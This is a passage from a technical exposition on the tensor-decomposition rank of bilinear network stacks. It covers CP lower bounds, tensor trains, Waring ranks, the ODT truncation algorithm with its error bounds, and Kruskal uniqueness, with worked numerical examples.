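The second network adds x₁² and x₂² first and squares the sum. All four weights equal 1, and the CP rank is 4.

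Zeros like those in the first network come from hand-picked matrices. In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning*, Cohen, Sharir and Shashua (2015) proved that such zeros are exceptional at every depth. They studied networks that cut an image into N patches and multiply them together two at a time, layer after layer. These networks correspond to hierarchical Tucker, and networks with a single hidden layer correspond to CP. Earlier work had shown the advantage of hierarchical Tucker over CP with specific tensors. Cohen and colleagues showed it for almost all weights, meaning all weights outside a set of zero volume, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing in.

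For a bilinear stack with L layers, let q be the smaller of r, the number of first-layer hidden units, and d, the number of inputs. For almost all weights, the tensor of a single output has CP rank at least q^(2^(L−1)). If r ≤ d, this equals the upper bound, so the CP rank is exactly that for almost all weights. If r > d, the lower bound is below the upper bound. For example, with 256 inputs and 1,024 hidden units, almost every two-layer stack has a CP rank between 65,536 and 1,048,576.

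The proof uses the same left-right matricisation and works upwards through the layers. For one layer, the matrix is an output's interaction matrix, which has rank q for almost all weights. The next layer forms outer products of two such tensors. Matricising an outer product gives the Kronecker product of the two matrices, in which each entry of one matrix multiplies a copy of the other. The rank of a Kronecker product is the product of the ranks, so the rank grows from q to q², then q⁴, and so on.

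However, an output is a weighted sum of these products, and a sum can have a lower rank than its terms. Cohen and colleagues handle this with determinants. A matrix has rank at least R if some R × R block of it has a nonzero determinant. That determinant is a polynomial in the network's weights, and a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of zero volume. Finding one choice of weights that makes the determinant nonzero therefore proves that the rank is at least R for almost all weights.

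The theorem also covers shared weights, which matters because a bilinear stack uses the same weights in every copy of a layer. However, Cohen and colleagues consider a stricter form of sharing that also makes the two inputs of each first-layer product equal, so every hidden unit squares a single linear function. A bilinear stack, where L and R differ, lies between their shared and unshared cases.

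The determinant argument still applies to the composed tensor. Suppose the first layer computes x₁² + … + x_q² and every later layer squares that number. The composed tensor is then a product of δ's, like the running example δ_ij δ_lm in the previous section, and its left-right matricisation contains an identity matrix with q^(2^(L−1)) rows. The determinant of this block is 1 for these weights, so it is not zero for all weights.

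A stack needs fewer components if each component has more internal structure. A CP component of a three-layer stack is a product of eight linear functions. If each component can instead be a product of four quadratic functions, almost every network of width 256 needs at least 65,536 components rather than 4.3 billion, by a second theorem of Cohen and colleagues. Each further level of structure inside the components reduces the number to its square root again.

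### Approximating the tensor and approximating the function

A tensor of high CP rank can sometimes be the limit of tensors of lower rank, as with x₁³x₂ in the previous section. Those lower ranks cannot fall below the bound of Cohen, Sharir and Shashua, because their proof relies on matrix rank, and a limit of matrices of rank below R also has rank below R. So if a tensor's left-right matricisation has rank R, tensors with fewer than R terms cannot approximate it arbitrarily closely.

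Cohen and colleagues conclude that a network with one hidden layer and fewer than q^(N/2) hidden units cannot approximate the deep network's function arbitrarily well in mean squared error. They do not estimate the smallest error such a network can reach, which could be tiny.

Their step from tensors to functions also requires N separate inputs. If the patches can vary independently, different tensors always give different functions. A bilinear stack puts the same x into every mode, so different tensors can compute the same function, as in the two small networks above, whose tensors have CP ranks 2 and 4. For a bilinear stack, the theorem therefore limits approximations of the composed tensor but not, directly, those of the function.

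### How the other ranks grow

At any depth, the multilinear rank along a mode of size d is at most d. Later layers cannot enlarge the input subspace spanned by the rows of L⁽¹⁾ and R⁽¹⁾, because only these matrices act directly on the input. In a Tucker decomposition, all the growth is therefore in the core.

The bond dimensions of the tree that matches the wiring never exceed the layer widths, however deep the stack. In rank growth, a tensor train falls between CP and this tree. Cutting the train after input copy j separates the first j copies from the rest. In the network's tree, these j copies form complete subtrees, one for each digit 1 in the binary form of j. In a five-layer stack with 32 copies, for example, a cut after copy 11 leaves subtrees of 8, 2 and 1 copies on the left, because 11 is 1011 in binary. The train's bond dimension at the cut is at most the product of the bond dimensions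 above these subtrees. The subtrees on the other side of the cut can be used instead if there are fewer of them.

Buczyńska, Buczyński and Michałek (2015), in *The Hackbusch Conjecture on tensor formats*, used this count to show that a balanced tree of depth L with bonds of at most r fits into a train with bonds of at most r^⌈L/2⌉ (L/2 is rounded up). They also proved Wolfgang Hackbusch's conjecture that some trees need bonds this large, whatever the order of the train. Their proof of the conjecture concerns trees whose nodes may all differ. The upper bound still holds for a stack, but smaller bonds might be enough there because the copies of a layer share weights.

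If the chain instead takes the left inputs of all first-layer products before the right inputs, the dimension of its middle bond is the rank of the left-right matricisation, which is q^(2^(L−1)) for almost all weights. The table compares the ranks for one output of a network with 256 inputs and every layer 256 wide.

| Layers | Multilinear rank, each input mode | Bonds of the matching tree | Train in the network's order | Train with all left inputs first |
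|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ≤ 256 | ≤ 256 | ≤ 256 | 256 |
| 2 | ≤ 256 | ≤ 256 | ≤ 256 | 65,536 |
| 3 | ≤ 256 | ≤ 256 | ≤ 65,536 | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
| 4 | ≤ 256 | ≤ 256 | ≤ 65,536 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

In the last column, which holds for almost all weights, the train has bonds as large as the CP rank.

A badly chosen tree has the same problem. In *Containments of Tensor Network Varieties*, Garzón Mora and Haase (2026) extended the comparison to any two binary trees over the same modes. They defined an exponent that measures how much the bonds must grow when one rewrites a tensor from one tree to the other, and bounded it by computer for all trees with up to eight leaves. A three-layer stack has eight input copies, one for each leaf. The exponent is at most n/2 for n leaves, so eight copies need bonds of at most r⁴. A tree that groups all the left inputs together reaches this limit for almost all stacks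 with r ≤ d.

CP is also an inefficient way to represent a chain. *Expressive power of recurrent neural networks* (Khrulkov, Novikov and Oseledets, 2017) proves that almost every tensor train with N modes has a CP rank of at least q^(N/2), where q is now the smaller of the mode size and the bond dimension. The paper studies recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and correspond to tensor trains. Its proof again uses the left-right matricisation and the product of δ's.

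The theorem allows every core of the train to be different. For trains whose middle cores are all equal, as in an ordinary recurrent network, Khrulkov and colleagues state the same bound only as a hypothesis. They tested it on 1,000 random six-mode trains for each combination of mode size from 2 to 10 and bond dimension from 2 to 20, and it held in every case.

Converting from CP to a tensor train or tree causes no comparable increase in rank, because a tensor with R CP terms can be written as a train or tree with bond dimensions of at most R.

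### What symmetrisation does to the count

All these bounds concern the composed tensor that the layers produce. Full symmetrisation can change its rank considerably.

A two-layer network can compute x₁x₂x₃x₄ by computing x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ in the first layer and multiplying them in the second. The composed tensor has a single nonzero entry, C₁₂₃₄ = 1, so its CP rank is 1. Full symmetrisation spreads this entry evenly over 24 positions. When the symmetrised tensor is matricised with two modes in the rows, the rows for the pair {1, 2} are nonzero only in the columns for {3, 4}, and likewise for the other pairs. There are six pairs, so the matrix has rank 6, and the symmetrised tensor has CP rank at least 6.

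The number rises further if every component must treat the four copies of x alike. Each component is then a fourth power, (a·x)⁴. Carlini, Catalisano and Geramita (2011), in *The Solution to Waring's Problem for Monomials*, call the smallest number of such powers the Waring rank of the polynomial. For x₁x₂x₃x₄ it is 8, as *Waring decompositions of monomials* (2012) states, and one way to write the eight powers is

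$$x_1x_2x_3x_4=\frac1{192}\sum_{\varepsilon_2,\varepsilon_3,\varepsilon_4=\pm1}\varepsilon_2\varepsilon_3\varepsilon_4\,(x_1+\varepsilon_2x_2+\varepsilon_3x_3+\varepsilon_4x_4)^4.$$

The function is easy to read as a single product because the output is zero whenever one of the four inputs is zero. In the sum of eight powers, the terms must cancel to give zero. At x = (1, 1, 1, 0), for example, the two terms largest in magnitude are 81/192 and −81/192.

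Carlini and colleagues found the Waring rank of every product of variables. A product of n different variables needs 2^(n−1) powers, so one eight-way product in a three-layer stack needs 128. Their result allows complex coefficients, whereas networks have real weights. *On the real rank of monomials* (2016) proves that the real and complex ranks agree exactly when the smallest exponent is 1. Every exponent is 1 in a product of different variables, so the figures of 8 and 128 hold for real weights too.

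The real and complex ranks differ when the same first-layer unit appears in both copies, which gives a term (u·x)²(v·x)². According to *Semialgebraic decomposition of real binary forms of a given degree's space* (2017), a product of powers of two variables with total degree d has real rank d, so writing this term as a combination of fourth powers of linear forms takes four real forms but only three complex ones.

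These figures give an upper bound for a whole two-layer stack with one output. There are r(r − 1)/2 pairs of different first-layer units, each needing at most eight powers, and r pairs of a unit with itself, each needing at most four. The total is at most 4r² powers, or 262,144 at r = 256. *Maximum Waring ranks of monomials* (2013) gives a general upper bound equal to the number of coefficients, which is about 183 million for degree 4 and 256 inputs.

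Comon's conjecture was that writing a symmetric tensor as a sum of outer products never takes more terms when every term must be symmetric. This is true for matrices, but *On Comon's and Strassen's conjectures* (2018) describes a counterexample by Shitov, an 800 × 800 × 800 tensor that is a sum of 903 outer products but not of 903 symmetric ones. Shitov's paper later received an erratum, and *A 27 x 27 x 27 counterexample to Comon's conjecture* (2026) gives a much smaller case.

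The theorem on N separate inputs left open how many terms the function needs when any tensor that computes it is allowed. Symmetrisation gives a lower bound. After full symmetrisation, a product of four linear functions contributes at most 6 to the rank of the matrix with two modes in the rows. For (x₁² + … + x₂₅₆²)², that rank is 256 × 257/2 = 32,896, so the function needs at least 5,483 products of four linear functions. This is the highest rank that the matrix can have for a symmetric tensor of this size, and the determinant argument extends the bound to almost all two-layer stacks of width 256. The same calculation for three layers gives a lower bound of about 2.6 million products. These bounds are well below 65,536 and 4.3 billion but still grow quickly with depth.

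### Random weights and trained weights

The lower bounds hold for weights drawn at random, which trained weights are not. Training might bring a network close to the exceptional set, where few terms are enough, but it is unlikely to land exactly in that set without a step that sets weights to zero, such as pruning. A trained stack therefore probably has full CP rank, though this does not determine how well a short CP decomposition can approximate its tensor.

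Two stacks with the same CP rank can differ widely in how well a few terms approximate them, even when the theorem applies equally to both. Suppose the first layer computes a weighted sum of ten squared inputs and the second layer squares that sum. If all the weights are nonzero, the composed tensor has CP rank 100. When the ten weights are equal, the best ten-term approximation captures 10% of the tensor's squared Frobenius norm. When each weight is half the one before it, the ten largest terms capture 98.4%.

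Khrulkov and colleagues trained tensor-train and CP networks to see whether the exponential gap appears in practice. On MNIST (handwritten digits), both kinds reached about 95% test accuracy with ranks below 5. On CIFAR-10 (60,000 small photographs in ten classes), the best test accuracy was 45% for the tensor-train network and 20% for the CP network. The tensor-train network also fitted the training images better at a given rank, but its advantage grew only polynomially. They suggest that the functions needed for natural images may lie in the exceptional set, that the optimiser may fail to find good low-rank solutions, or that the feature maps applied to each image patch, which are not part of the theory, may affect the results.

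The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The CP networks sometimes performed worse at higher rank, which suggests optimisation problems, so their accuracy does not reliably indicate how many CP terms the trained tensor trains would have needed.

Dooms and colleagues found effective bond dimensions far below the layer width in one three-layer χ-net, but a stack with small bond dimensions can still need many CP terms. If a three-layer stack uses only ten input directions, the lower bound for almost all weights is still 10⁴ terms. Using fewer directions lowers the base of this bound but doesn't change the exponent, 2^(L−1).

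## How can a deep stack be decomposed without writing its tensor down?

A three-layer stack of width 256 can need billions of CP terms, but no bond in its tree takes more than 256 values. The ODT (Orthogonalisation, Diagonalisation and Truncation) algorithm of Dooms and colleagues works on those bonds. For each bond, it finds the same singular values as an SVD of the whole composed tensor matricised at that bond. It never handles an array larger than the tensor of one layer.

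ODT applies to networks built only from linear and bilinear maps. A χ-net has a linear embedding, then bilinear layers, then a linear unembedding. Normalisation is usually neither linear nor bilinear, because it divides each input's activations by their own size. Dooms and colleagues divide by a single average instead. This average is fixed after training, so they multiply the scaling factor into a neighbouring matrix.

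### The algorithm step by step

Let T⁽ⁱ⁾ be the tensor of layer i, and let bond i be the bond that carries that layer's output. Bond 0 carries the embedding's output. In the unfolded tree of an L-layer stack, bond i occurs 2^(L−i) times.

ODT first replaces each layer's tensor with its symmetric version from the first section. This leaves the function unchanged but makes the left and right inputs of every layer interchangeable. Suppose the second layer returns y₁y₂ and its interaction matrix has a 1 in row 1, column 2 and zeros elsewhere. Only y₁ matters on the left input and only y₂ on the right, so an algorithm that examined just the left input would discard y₂. Since both inputs share the same first layer, the output would become zero. After symmetrisation, the matrix has ½ in both off-diagonal positions, so y₁ and y₂ matter equally on each side.

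The next step, orthogonalisation, runs from input to output. Matricise layer i into a matrix M_i with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs. An RQ decomposition splits this matrix into

$$M_i=S_iQ_i,\qquad Q_iQ_i^{\mathsf T}=I,$$

where S_i is a small triangular matrix and the rows of Q_i are perpendicular and have length 1. (The usual name for S_i is R, which would clash with the right weight matrix.) ODT keeps Q_i as the new layer i and pushes S_i into both inputs of the next layer:

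$$T^{(i+1)}_{kab}\;\leftarrow\;\sum_{c,d}T^{(i+1)}_{kcd}\,(S_i)_{ca}\,(S_i)_{db}.$$

The embedding goes through the same step before layer 1, and the last remainder, S_L, goes into the unembedding U. The network still computes the same function, but U now contains everything in the network that is not orthonormal.

ODT then works back from output to input and computes a Gram matrix for each bond. Cutting one copy of bond i splits the composed tensor into a sum Σ_b u_b ∘ w_b, where u_b is the tensor below the cut for hidden index b, and w_b is everything else. The Gram matrix G_i contains the inner products between the tensors w_b. Computing these directly would be infeasible. For bond 1 of a three-layer stack of width 256, each w_b still has six input modes, and so 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries for every output.

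Orthogonality makes this cheap. If the tensors u_b below a bond are orthonormal, so are all their products u_b ∘ u_c, and the next layer's orthonormal rows combine those products into another orthonormal set. Every complete subtree in the network is therefore orthonormal. When one contracts w_b with w_b′, each subtree that hangs off to the side meets its own copy, and the pair reduces to an identity matrix. All that remains is the single path from the cut up to the output:

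$$G_L=U^{\mathsf T}U,\qquad (G_{i-1})_{ab}=\sum_{k,l,c}T^{(i)}_{kac}\,(G_i)_{kl}\,T^{(i)}_{lbc}.$$

For bond 1 of the three-layer stack, this requires applying the formula on the right twice, once with layer 3 and once with layer 2.

All 2^(L−i) copies of a bond share one Gram matrix, because the swaps that let Tucker use one matrix for every input mode also exchange these copies. Without symmetrisation, different copies could need different directions, which a network with shared weights could not provide.

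ODT diagonalises each Gram matrix as

$$G_i=V_i\Lambda_iV_i^{\mathsf T}.$$

The columns of V_i are the bond's directions. The eigenvalues in Λ_i are the squares of the bond's singular values, because the orthonormal tensors below the cut do not affect lengths. To truncate, ODT keeps the r_i columns with the largest eigenvalues, then multiplies the output of layer i by their transpose and both inputs of layer i + 1 by the columns themselves. The bond then has dimension r_i instead of h, the layer width. Keeping all the columns leaves the function unchanged and only rotates the hidden values on each bond so that they are ordered by decreasing weight in the whole network.

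### Why a layer-by-layer SVD misleads

If the first layer computes y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₂², and the second returns y₁² + 0.1y₂², the output is x₁⁴ + 0.1x₂⁴. The composed tensor has only two nonzero entries, C₁₁₁₁ = 1 and C₂₂₂₂ = 0.1. Matricising it at the middle bond gives a 4 × 4 diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 1, 0, 0 and 0.1, so its nonzero singular values are 1 and 0.1.

ODT finds the same values from the layers. The first layer, with columns in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, is

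$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its rows are already orthonormal, so S₁ is the identity. The second layer has a single output, with interaction matrix Q = diag(1, 0.1). Orthogonalising a single output gains nothing, so the recursion can start from G₂ = 1. It gives G₁ = QQᵀ = diag(1, 0.01), and the square roots of the eigenvalues of G₁ are 1 and 0.1.

Now suppose the first layer returns ỹ₂ = 100x₂² instead of x₂², and the second layer compensates by multiplying ỹ₂² by 0.00001. The network computes exactly what it did before, but an SVD of the first layer alone now gives ỹ₂ the singular value 100 and y₁ the singular value 1.

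ODT's orthogonalisation step removes the change. The RQ decomposition of the first layer gives S₁ = diag(1, 100) and the same Q₁ as before. Pushing S₁ into both inputs of the second layer multiplies the weight 0.00001 by 100², which restores it to 0.1, and the rest of the calculation is the same as before. The table lists the singular values that each method assigns to the two hidden values.

| Method | y₁, original | y₂, original | y₁, rescaled | y₂, rescaled |
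|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| SVD of layer 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| ODT | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

If the middle bond can keep only one value, truncating with the SVD of the rescaled first layer gives a network that returns 0.1x₂⁴ and loses x₁⁴, a relative error of 99.5% in the Frobenius norm. ODT keeps y₁, and its error is 10%.

Rescaling is one case of gauge freedom. On any bond, one can insert a matrix and its inverse, then absorb the first into the layer below and the second into the layer above, without changing the composed tensor. Training need not produce a version in which the size of a hidden value reflects its importance. Even in the original network, the SVD of layer 1 ranks y₁ and y₂ equally, because the factor of 0.1 is in layer 2. The SVD of layer 2 is correct in that network only because the rows of layer 1 happen to be orthonormal, a condition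 that ODT creates at every bond. Separate SVDs and ODT can give very different results in a trained network. On the house-number model of Dooms and colleagues, the effective bond dimensions were 83 to 229 with separate SVDs and 2 to 13 with ODT.

### From the hierarchical SVD to ODT

Most of this procedure predates χ-nets. Grasedyck's *Hierarchical Singular Value Decomposition of Tensors* (2009) introduced the SVD-based truncation for hierarchical Tucker trees that ODT adapts, and rigorously analyzed its errors. Dooms and colleagues also credit a 2009 paper by Oseledets and Tyrtyshnikov.

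The truncation algorithm in *Learning with tree-based tensor formats* (Grelier, Nouy and Chevreuil, 2018) closely matches ODT at each step. It orthogonalises a tree from the leaves to the root with QR decompositions, computes Gram matrices from the root to the leaves and discards the small eigenvalues of each. However, every node in these trees has its own tensor and every leaf its own variable. ODT adds a way to handle shared weights. Symmetrising the layers gives all copies of a bond the same leading directions, so one truncation per layer truncates the entire unfolded tree and the result is still an ordinary stack.

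The error bound comes from the same source. Let σ_{i,m} be the singular values at bond i, in decreasing order. If the directions dropped at every bond satisfy

$$\sum_{m>r_i}\sigma_{i,m}^2\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2^{L+1}-1}\sum_m\sigma_{i,m}^2,$$

then the truncated tensor C′ satisfies

$$\lVert C-C'\rVert_F\le\varepsilon\,\lVert C\rVert_F.$$

The denominator 2^(L+1) − 1 is the number of bonds in the unfolded tree, counting every copy. Cutting one copy of a bond is an orthogonal projection of the composed tensor. Applying several such projections in turn gives a squared error of at most the sum of the squared errors that each would cause alone. *Multilevel Adaptive-Rank Methods for Linear and Nonlinear Systems* (2026) gives the rule for a general tree over d modes, with 2d − 3 in the denominator. A composed tensor has d = 2^L + 1 modes, so 2d − 3 equals 2^(L+1) − 1 and the two rules agree.

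Dooms and colleagues print the condition with the squared Frobenius norm of the Gram matrix in place of the sums above. Taken literally, this adds up fourth powers of singular values and is too lenient. In the example, it would allow y₂ to be dropped with an error bound of 2.6%, but the actual error is 10%. The condition with squared singular values, which Grelier and colleagues use, gives a bound of 26%. Adding up only the two cuts actually made, one for each copy of the middle bond, tightens the bound to 14%.

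Depth makes the rule stricter. For a total error of 10%, a three-layer stack may lose 0.067% of its squared norm at each bond, and a ten-layer stack only 0.0005%. The guarantee relative to the best possible result also weakens with depth, because the factor √(2N − 3) for hierarchical Tucker becomes √(2^(L+1) − 1) for an L-layer stack, which is 2.6 for two layers and 3.9 for three. The best possible result may come from a tree with different weights in every copy of a layer. For a tensor train, *Tensor completion in hierarchical tensor representations* (2014) gives the smaller factor √(N − 1), which is 2.8 for a tensor of order nine.

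### What the error bound covers

The bound limits the distance between two tensors but not the change in accuracy or loss. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work.

Grelier and colleagues approximate functions of independent random variables, with one variable per leaf. They choose basis functions that make the squared norm of the tensor equal the average squared value of the function, so a 10% error in the tensor is a 10% root-mean-square error in the function. The same would hold for a bilinear stack if each of the 2^L input modes received its own independent random input whose entries, apart from the constant, were uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1. A real stack receives the same x in every mode, so the equality does not hold.

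ODT can also keep directions that aren't needed to compute the function. The first section described two small networks for (x₁² + x₂²)². The first network has the hidden values x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂², and its second layer weights their squares by 4 and 1. The symmetric interaction matrices of these hidden values are perpendicular and have lengths √½ and √2. Orthogonalisation therefore turns the second layer's diag(4, 1) into diag(2, 2), and ODT finds two equally important directions. Dropping either one causes an error of 71%. The other network has the single hidden value x₁² + x₂², and ODT finds one direction with singular value 2. A middle bond of dimension 1 is therefore enough for the function, but ODT can't reach it from the first network because it only reduces that network's composed tensor and doesn't search for other tensors that compute the same function.

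### Time and memory

Dooms and colleagues give ODT's running time as O(Lh⁴) for a stack of L layers of width h. Each layer's matrix has h rows and h² columns, so its RQ decomposition takes on the order of h⁴ operations. Pushing the remainder into the next layer and computing a Gram matrix each take about as many. Diagonalising the h × h Gram matrix takes only about h³.

An ordinary hierarchical Tucker tree requires more computation because its nodes all differ. *Multilevel Adaptive-Rank Methods* gives a computational complexity of O(dnr² + dr⁴) for orthogonalising or truncating a tree with d modes of size n and ranks of at most r. For an unfolded stack, d is about 2^L, so the computation doubles with each layer. A ten-layer stack unfolds into 1,023 interior nodes, but ODT processes only ten layer tensors.

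Dooms and colleagues report that running time is rarely a problem for ODT, but that memory is the main bottleneck for wide models. ODT needs O(h³) memory because it writes out each layer's tensor in full instead of keeping it as the three matrices L, R and D. The table shows the sizes at four bytes per number.

| Width h | One layer tensor, h³ numbers | One h × h matrix | h⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 67 MB | 0.26 MB | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
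| 1,024 | 4.3 GB | 4.2 MB | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 4,096 | 275 GB | 67 MB | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

Numerical precision is a smaller concern. The eigenvalues of a Gram matrix are squared singular values, so in arithmetic with about seven digits, rounding errors obscure any singular value below roughly 1/4,000 of the largest. A truncation would discard the corresponding directions anyway.

### A recursion that keeps the layers factored

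Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues measured how similar two networks are using inner products between the networks' composed tensors. They adapted the Gram matrices of Dooms and colleagues into a recursion that computes these inner products using only the matrices L, R and D.

Their recursion runs from input to output. Let A and B be two networks, and let Γ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the matrix of inner products between the hidden values of A and those of B after layer i, each regarded as a tensor over the inputs. At the input, Γ⁽⁰⁾ is the identity. For each layer, with Γ standing for the previous layer's matrix, one computes

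$$E_{\parallel}=(L_A\Gamma L_B^{\mathsf T})\odot(R_A\Gamma R_B^{\mathsf T}),\qquad E_{\times}=(L_A\Gamma R_B^{\mathsf T})\odot(R_A\Gamma L_B^{\mathsf T}),$$

$$\Gamma^{(i)}=\tfrac12\,D_A\,(E_{\parallel}+E_{\times})\,D_B^{\mathsf T}.$$

The entrywise products appear because each hidden unit is an outer product, and the inner product of two outer products is the product of the inner products of their factors. E_∥ pairs left factors with left and right with right, while E_× pairs left with right, which accounts for the symmetrisation. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that only one network needs to be symmetrised at each step, because permuting the input copies commutes with applying Γ to each of them. This requires two entrywise products instead of the four that symmetrising both networks would seem to require.

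The published formula lacks the factor ½. Each layer therefore squares the extra factor from the layer before and doubles it, so the inner products are 2, 8 and 128 times too large for one, two and three layers. A similarity measure that divides by the norms of both networks is unaffected because the extra factor cancels. The recursion gives correct absolute norms only if the ½ is restored.

The network with hidden values x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂² provides a check. Compared with itself, its first layer has

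$$E_{\parallel}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad E_{\times}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Gamma^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal contains the squared lengths ½ and 2 found earlier. The second layer squares these entries to ¼ and 4 and weights them by 4² and 1², which gives 4 + 4 = 8. This is the squared norm of the composed tensor, whose eight nonzero entries are all 1 or −1.

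If every width is h, each layer needs on the order of h³ operations and h² memory. At width 4,096, the largest array is a 67 MB matrix instead of a 275 GB tensor.

### What each method can compute

The recursion can compare two different networks, while ODT analyses one network at a time. The networks need the same inputs, outputs and number of layers, but their hidden widths can differ because Γ does not have to be square. The trace of the final matrix is the inner product of the two composed tensors, and each diagonal entry is one output's contribution. Subtracting two such inner products gives the inner product of one network with the difference of two others.

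It can also replace the error bound by an exact figure. For a network and its truncated version,

$$\lVert C-C'\rVert_F^2=\lVert C\rVert_F^2-2\langle C,C'\rangle+\lVert C'\rVert_F^2,$$

and the recursion supplies all three terms. In the example with y₁² + 0.1y₂², dropping y₂ gives 1.01 − 2 + 1 = 0.01, so the relative error is 10%, where the bound allowed 14% or 26%. This works for any way of truncating the network, including the layer-by-layer SVD.

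However, the recursion alone can't correctly rank the directions on a bond. Γ⁽ⁱ⁾ depends only on the layers up to i, so it measures how large the hidden values are and how much they overlap, but not what later layers do with them. In the rescaled example, Γ⁽¹⁾ is diag(1, 10,000), which ranks ỹ₂ first, as the SVD of layer 1 did. ODT ranks directions correctly because it also works back from the output, and it returns a smaller network.

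The backward pass has a factored form too. Let Γ be the matrix Γ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ of the network with itself, let L, R and D be the matrices of layer i, and let K = DᵀG_iD. Without any prior orthogonalisation, the Gram matrix one bond further down is

$$\begin{aligned}G_{i-1}=\tfrac14\big[&L^{\mathsf T}(K\odot R\Gamma R^{\mathsf T})L+L^{\mathsf T}(K\odot R\Gamma L^{\mathsf T})R\\&+R^{\mathsf T}(K\odot L\Gamma R^{\mathsf T})L+R^{\mathsf T}(K\odot L\Gamma L^{\mathsf T})R\big].\end{aligned}$$

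The squared singular values at a bond are then the eigenvalues of the product of its two matrices, Γ⁽ⁱ⁾G_i. In the rescaled example, the forward matrix is diag(1, 10,000) and the backward matrix is diag(1, 0.000001). Each is misleading alone, but their product is diag(1, 0.01), which gives the singular values 1 and 0.1 again.

This combination yields ODT's singular values with about h³ operations per layer and h² memory. The truncation can also stay factored, because changing a bond's basis only multiplies D in the layer below and L and R in the layer above. The O(h³) memory requirement therefore comes from writing out the layer tensors, which isn't needed to rank the directions.

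## Are the components unique, or do they depend on the chosen format?

Suppose one output of a bilinear layer is x₁x₂. One can read it as a gate, in which each input scales the effect of the other. But it also equals

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2,$$

which looks like two detectors working against each other, one for the sum of the inputs and one for their difference. Replacing x₁ by cx₁ and x₂ by x₂/c gives a different pair of squares for every nonzero c. All these expressions agree on every input, so no test of the network's outputs can show which is the right one to read. If a format leaves such choices open, its components partly reflect the method that produced them.

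### Kruskal's condition for CP

A matrix of rank 2 or more can be written as a sum of outer products in infinitely many ways, and the SVD selects one by requiring perpendicular vectors. But in 1977 Kruskal proved that a CP decomposition of a tensor of order three or higher can be unique with no extra requirement, except that the terms can be reordered and the vectors within a term can be rescaled as long as their product stays the same.

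Kruskal's theorem uses a stricter notion of rank. The Kruskal rank of a list of vectors is the largest k for which every choice of k vectors from the list is linearly independent. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have Kruskal rank 2. The vectors (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) have ordinary rank 2 but Kruskal rank 1, because the first two are proportional.

Let k_j be the Kruskal rank of the vectors that a CP decomposition with R terms uses in mode j. Lovitz and Petrov (2021), in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, give the version for m modes, which Sidiropoulos and Bro proved in 2000. If

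$$2R\le\sum_{j=1}^{m}(k_j-1)+1,$$

the tensor has no other CP decomposition with R terms or fewer. For three modes, the right-hand side is k₁ + k₂ + k₃ − 2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) points out. It is also sharp, because uniqueness can fail when 2R exceeds the right-hand side by one.

A Kruskal rank can't exceed the size of its mode, so for a two-layer stack with d inputs and d outputs, the condition can hold for at most (5d − 4)/2 terms. The table compares this limit, for width 256, with the number of terms that composition can produce.

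| Layers | Modes | Terms covered by Kruskal's condition, at most | Terms from composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 383 | 256 |
| 2 | 5 | 638 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 9 | 1,148 | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
| 4 | 17 | 2,168 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

For a single layer of width 256 with generic weights, the hidden units are the only CP decomposition of the layer's tensor with 256 terms or fewer. For two layers, the uniqueness condition covers about 1% of the terms.

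Kruskal's condition fails at any width when applied directly to the composed decomposition. Each term belongs to a pair (a, b) of first-layer hidden units and has the input vectors u_a, v_a, u_b and v_b. The vector u_a appears in r terms, so the Kruskal rank is 1 in every input mode.

Regrouping the modes solves this. Lovitz and Petrov note that when there are four or more modes, several can be treated as one. The left-right grouping from the section on rank growth pairs u_a with u_b and v_a with v_b, and keeps the output as the third mode. If r ≤ d, both sets of r² vectors are independent for almost all weights, as before, so both groups have Kruskal rank r². If there are also at least two outputs and at least two values on the middle bond, then for almost all weights no two output vectors are proportional, so their Kruskal rank is at least 2. The condition becomes 2r² ≤ r² + r² + 2 − 2,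 which holds with equality.

The full CP decomposition of a two-layer stack is unique for almost all weights with r ≤ d. An exact decomposition recovers the rows of L⁽¹⁾ and R⁽¹⁾, which are already in the model's weights.

Interpretation requires a much shorter list of terms, which can only approximate the tensor. A list of 100 terms in general position easily meets Kruskal's condition, but the theorem then guarantees uniqueness only for the decomposition of their sum. A different 100 terms might approximate the trained tensor equally well.

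Lovitz and Petrov also prove a weaker kind of uniqueness. If the inequality holds with ordinary ranks in place of Kruskal ranks, then in any other decomposition with at most R terms, some of the terms add up to the same tensor as some of the original ones. Groups of components can therefore be well determined even if the individual components are not.

### Different tensors for the same function

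Swapping row a of L⁽¹⁾ with row a of R⁽¹⁾ changes the composed tensor and its CP components but not the function. The CP decomposition is unique partly because the tensor depends on which matrix each vector came from, even though the outputs do not.

Symmetrising the layer removes the detail but makes the decomposition ambiguous again. Hidden unit a then contributes the matrix ½(u_a∘v_a + v_a∘u_a), which usually has rank 2 and so can be split in infinitely many ways, including into the two squares at the start of this section. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that even full symmetrisation, which gives each polynomial exactly one symmetric tensor (a correspondence called polarisation), may leave that tensor with many decompositions.

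A more direct approach is to ask which networks compute a given function. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, study networks that raise each hidden value to a fixed power between linear maps. When the power is 2, these networks are bilinear stacks with L = R in every layer. They call an architecture finitely identifiable if, for almost all weights, only finitely many networks of the same shape compute the same function, counting networks that differ only in the scaling or order of their hidden units as one.

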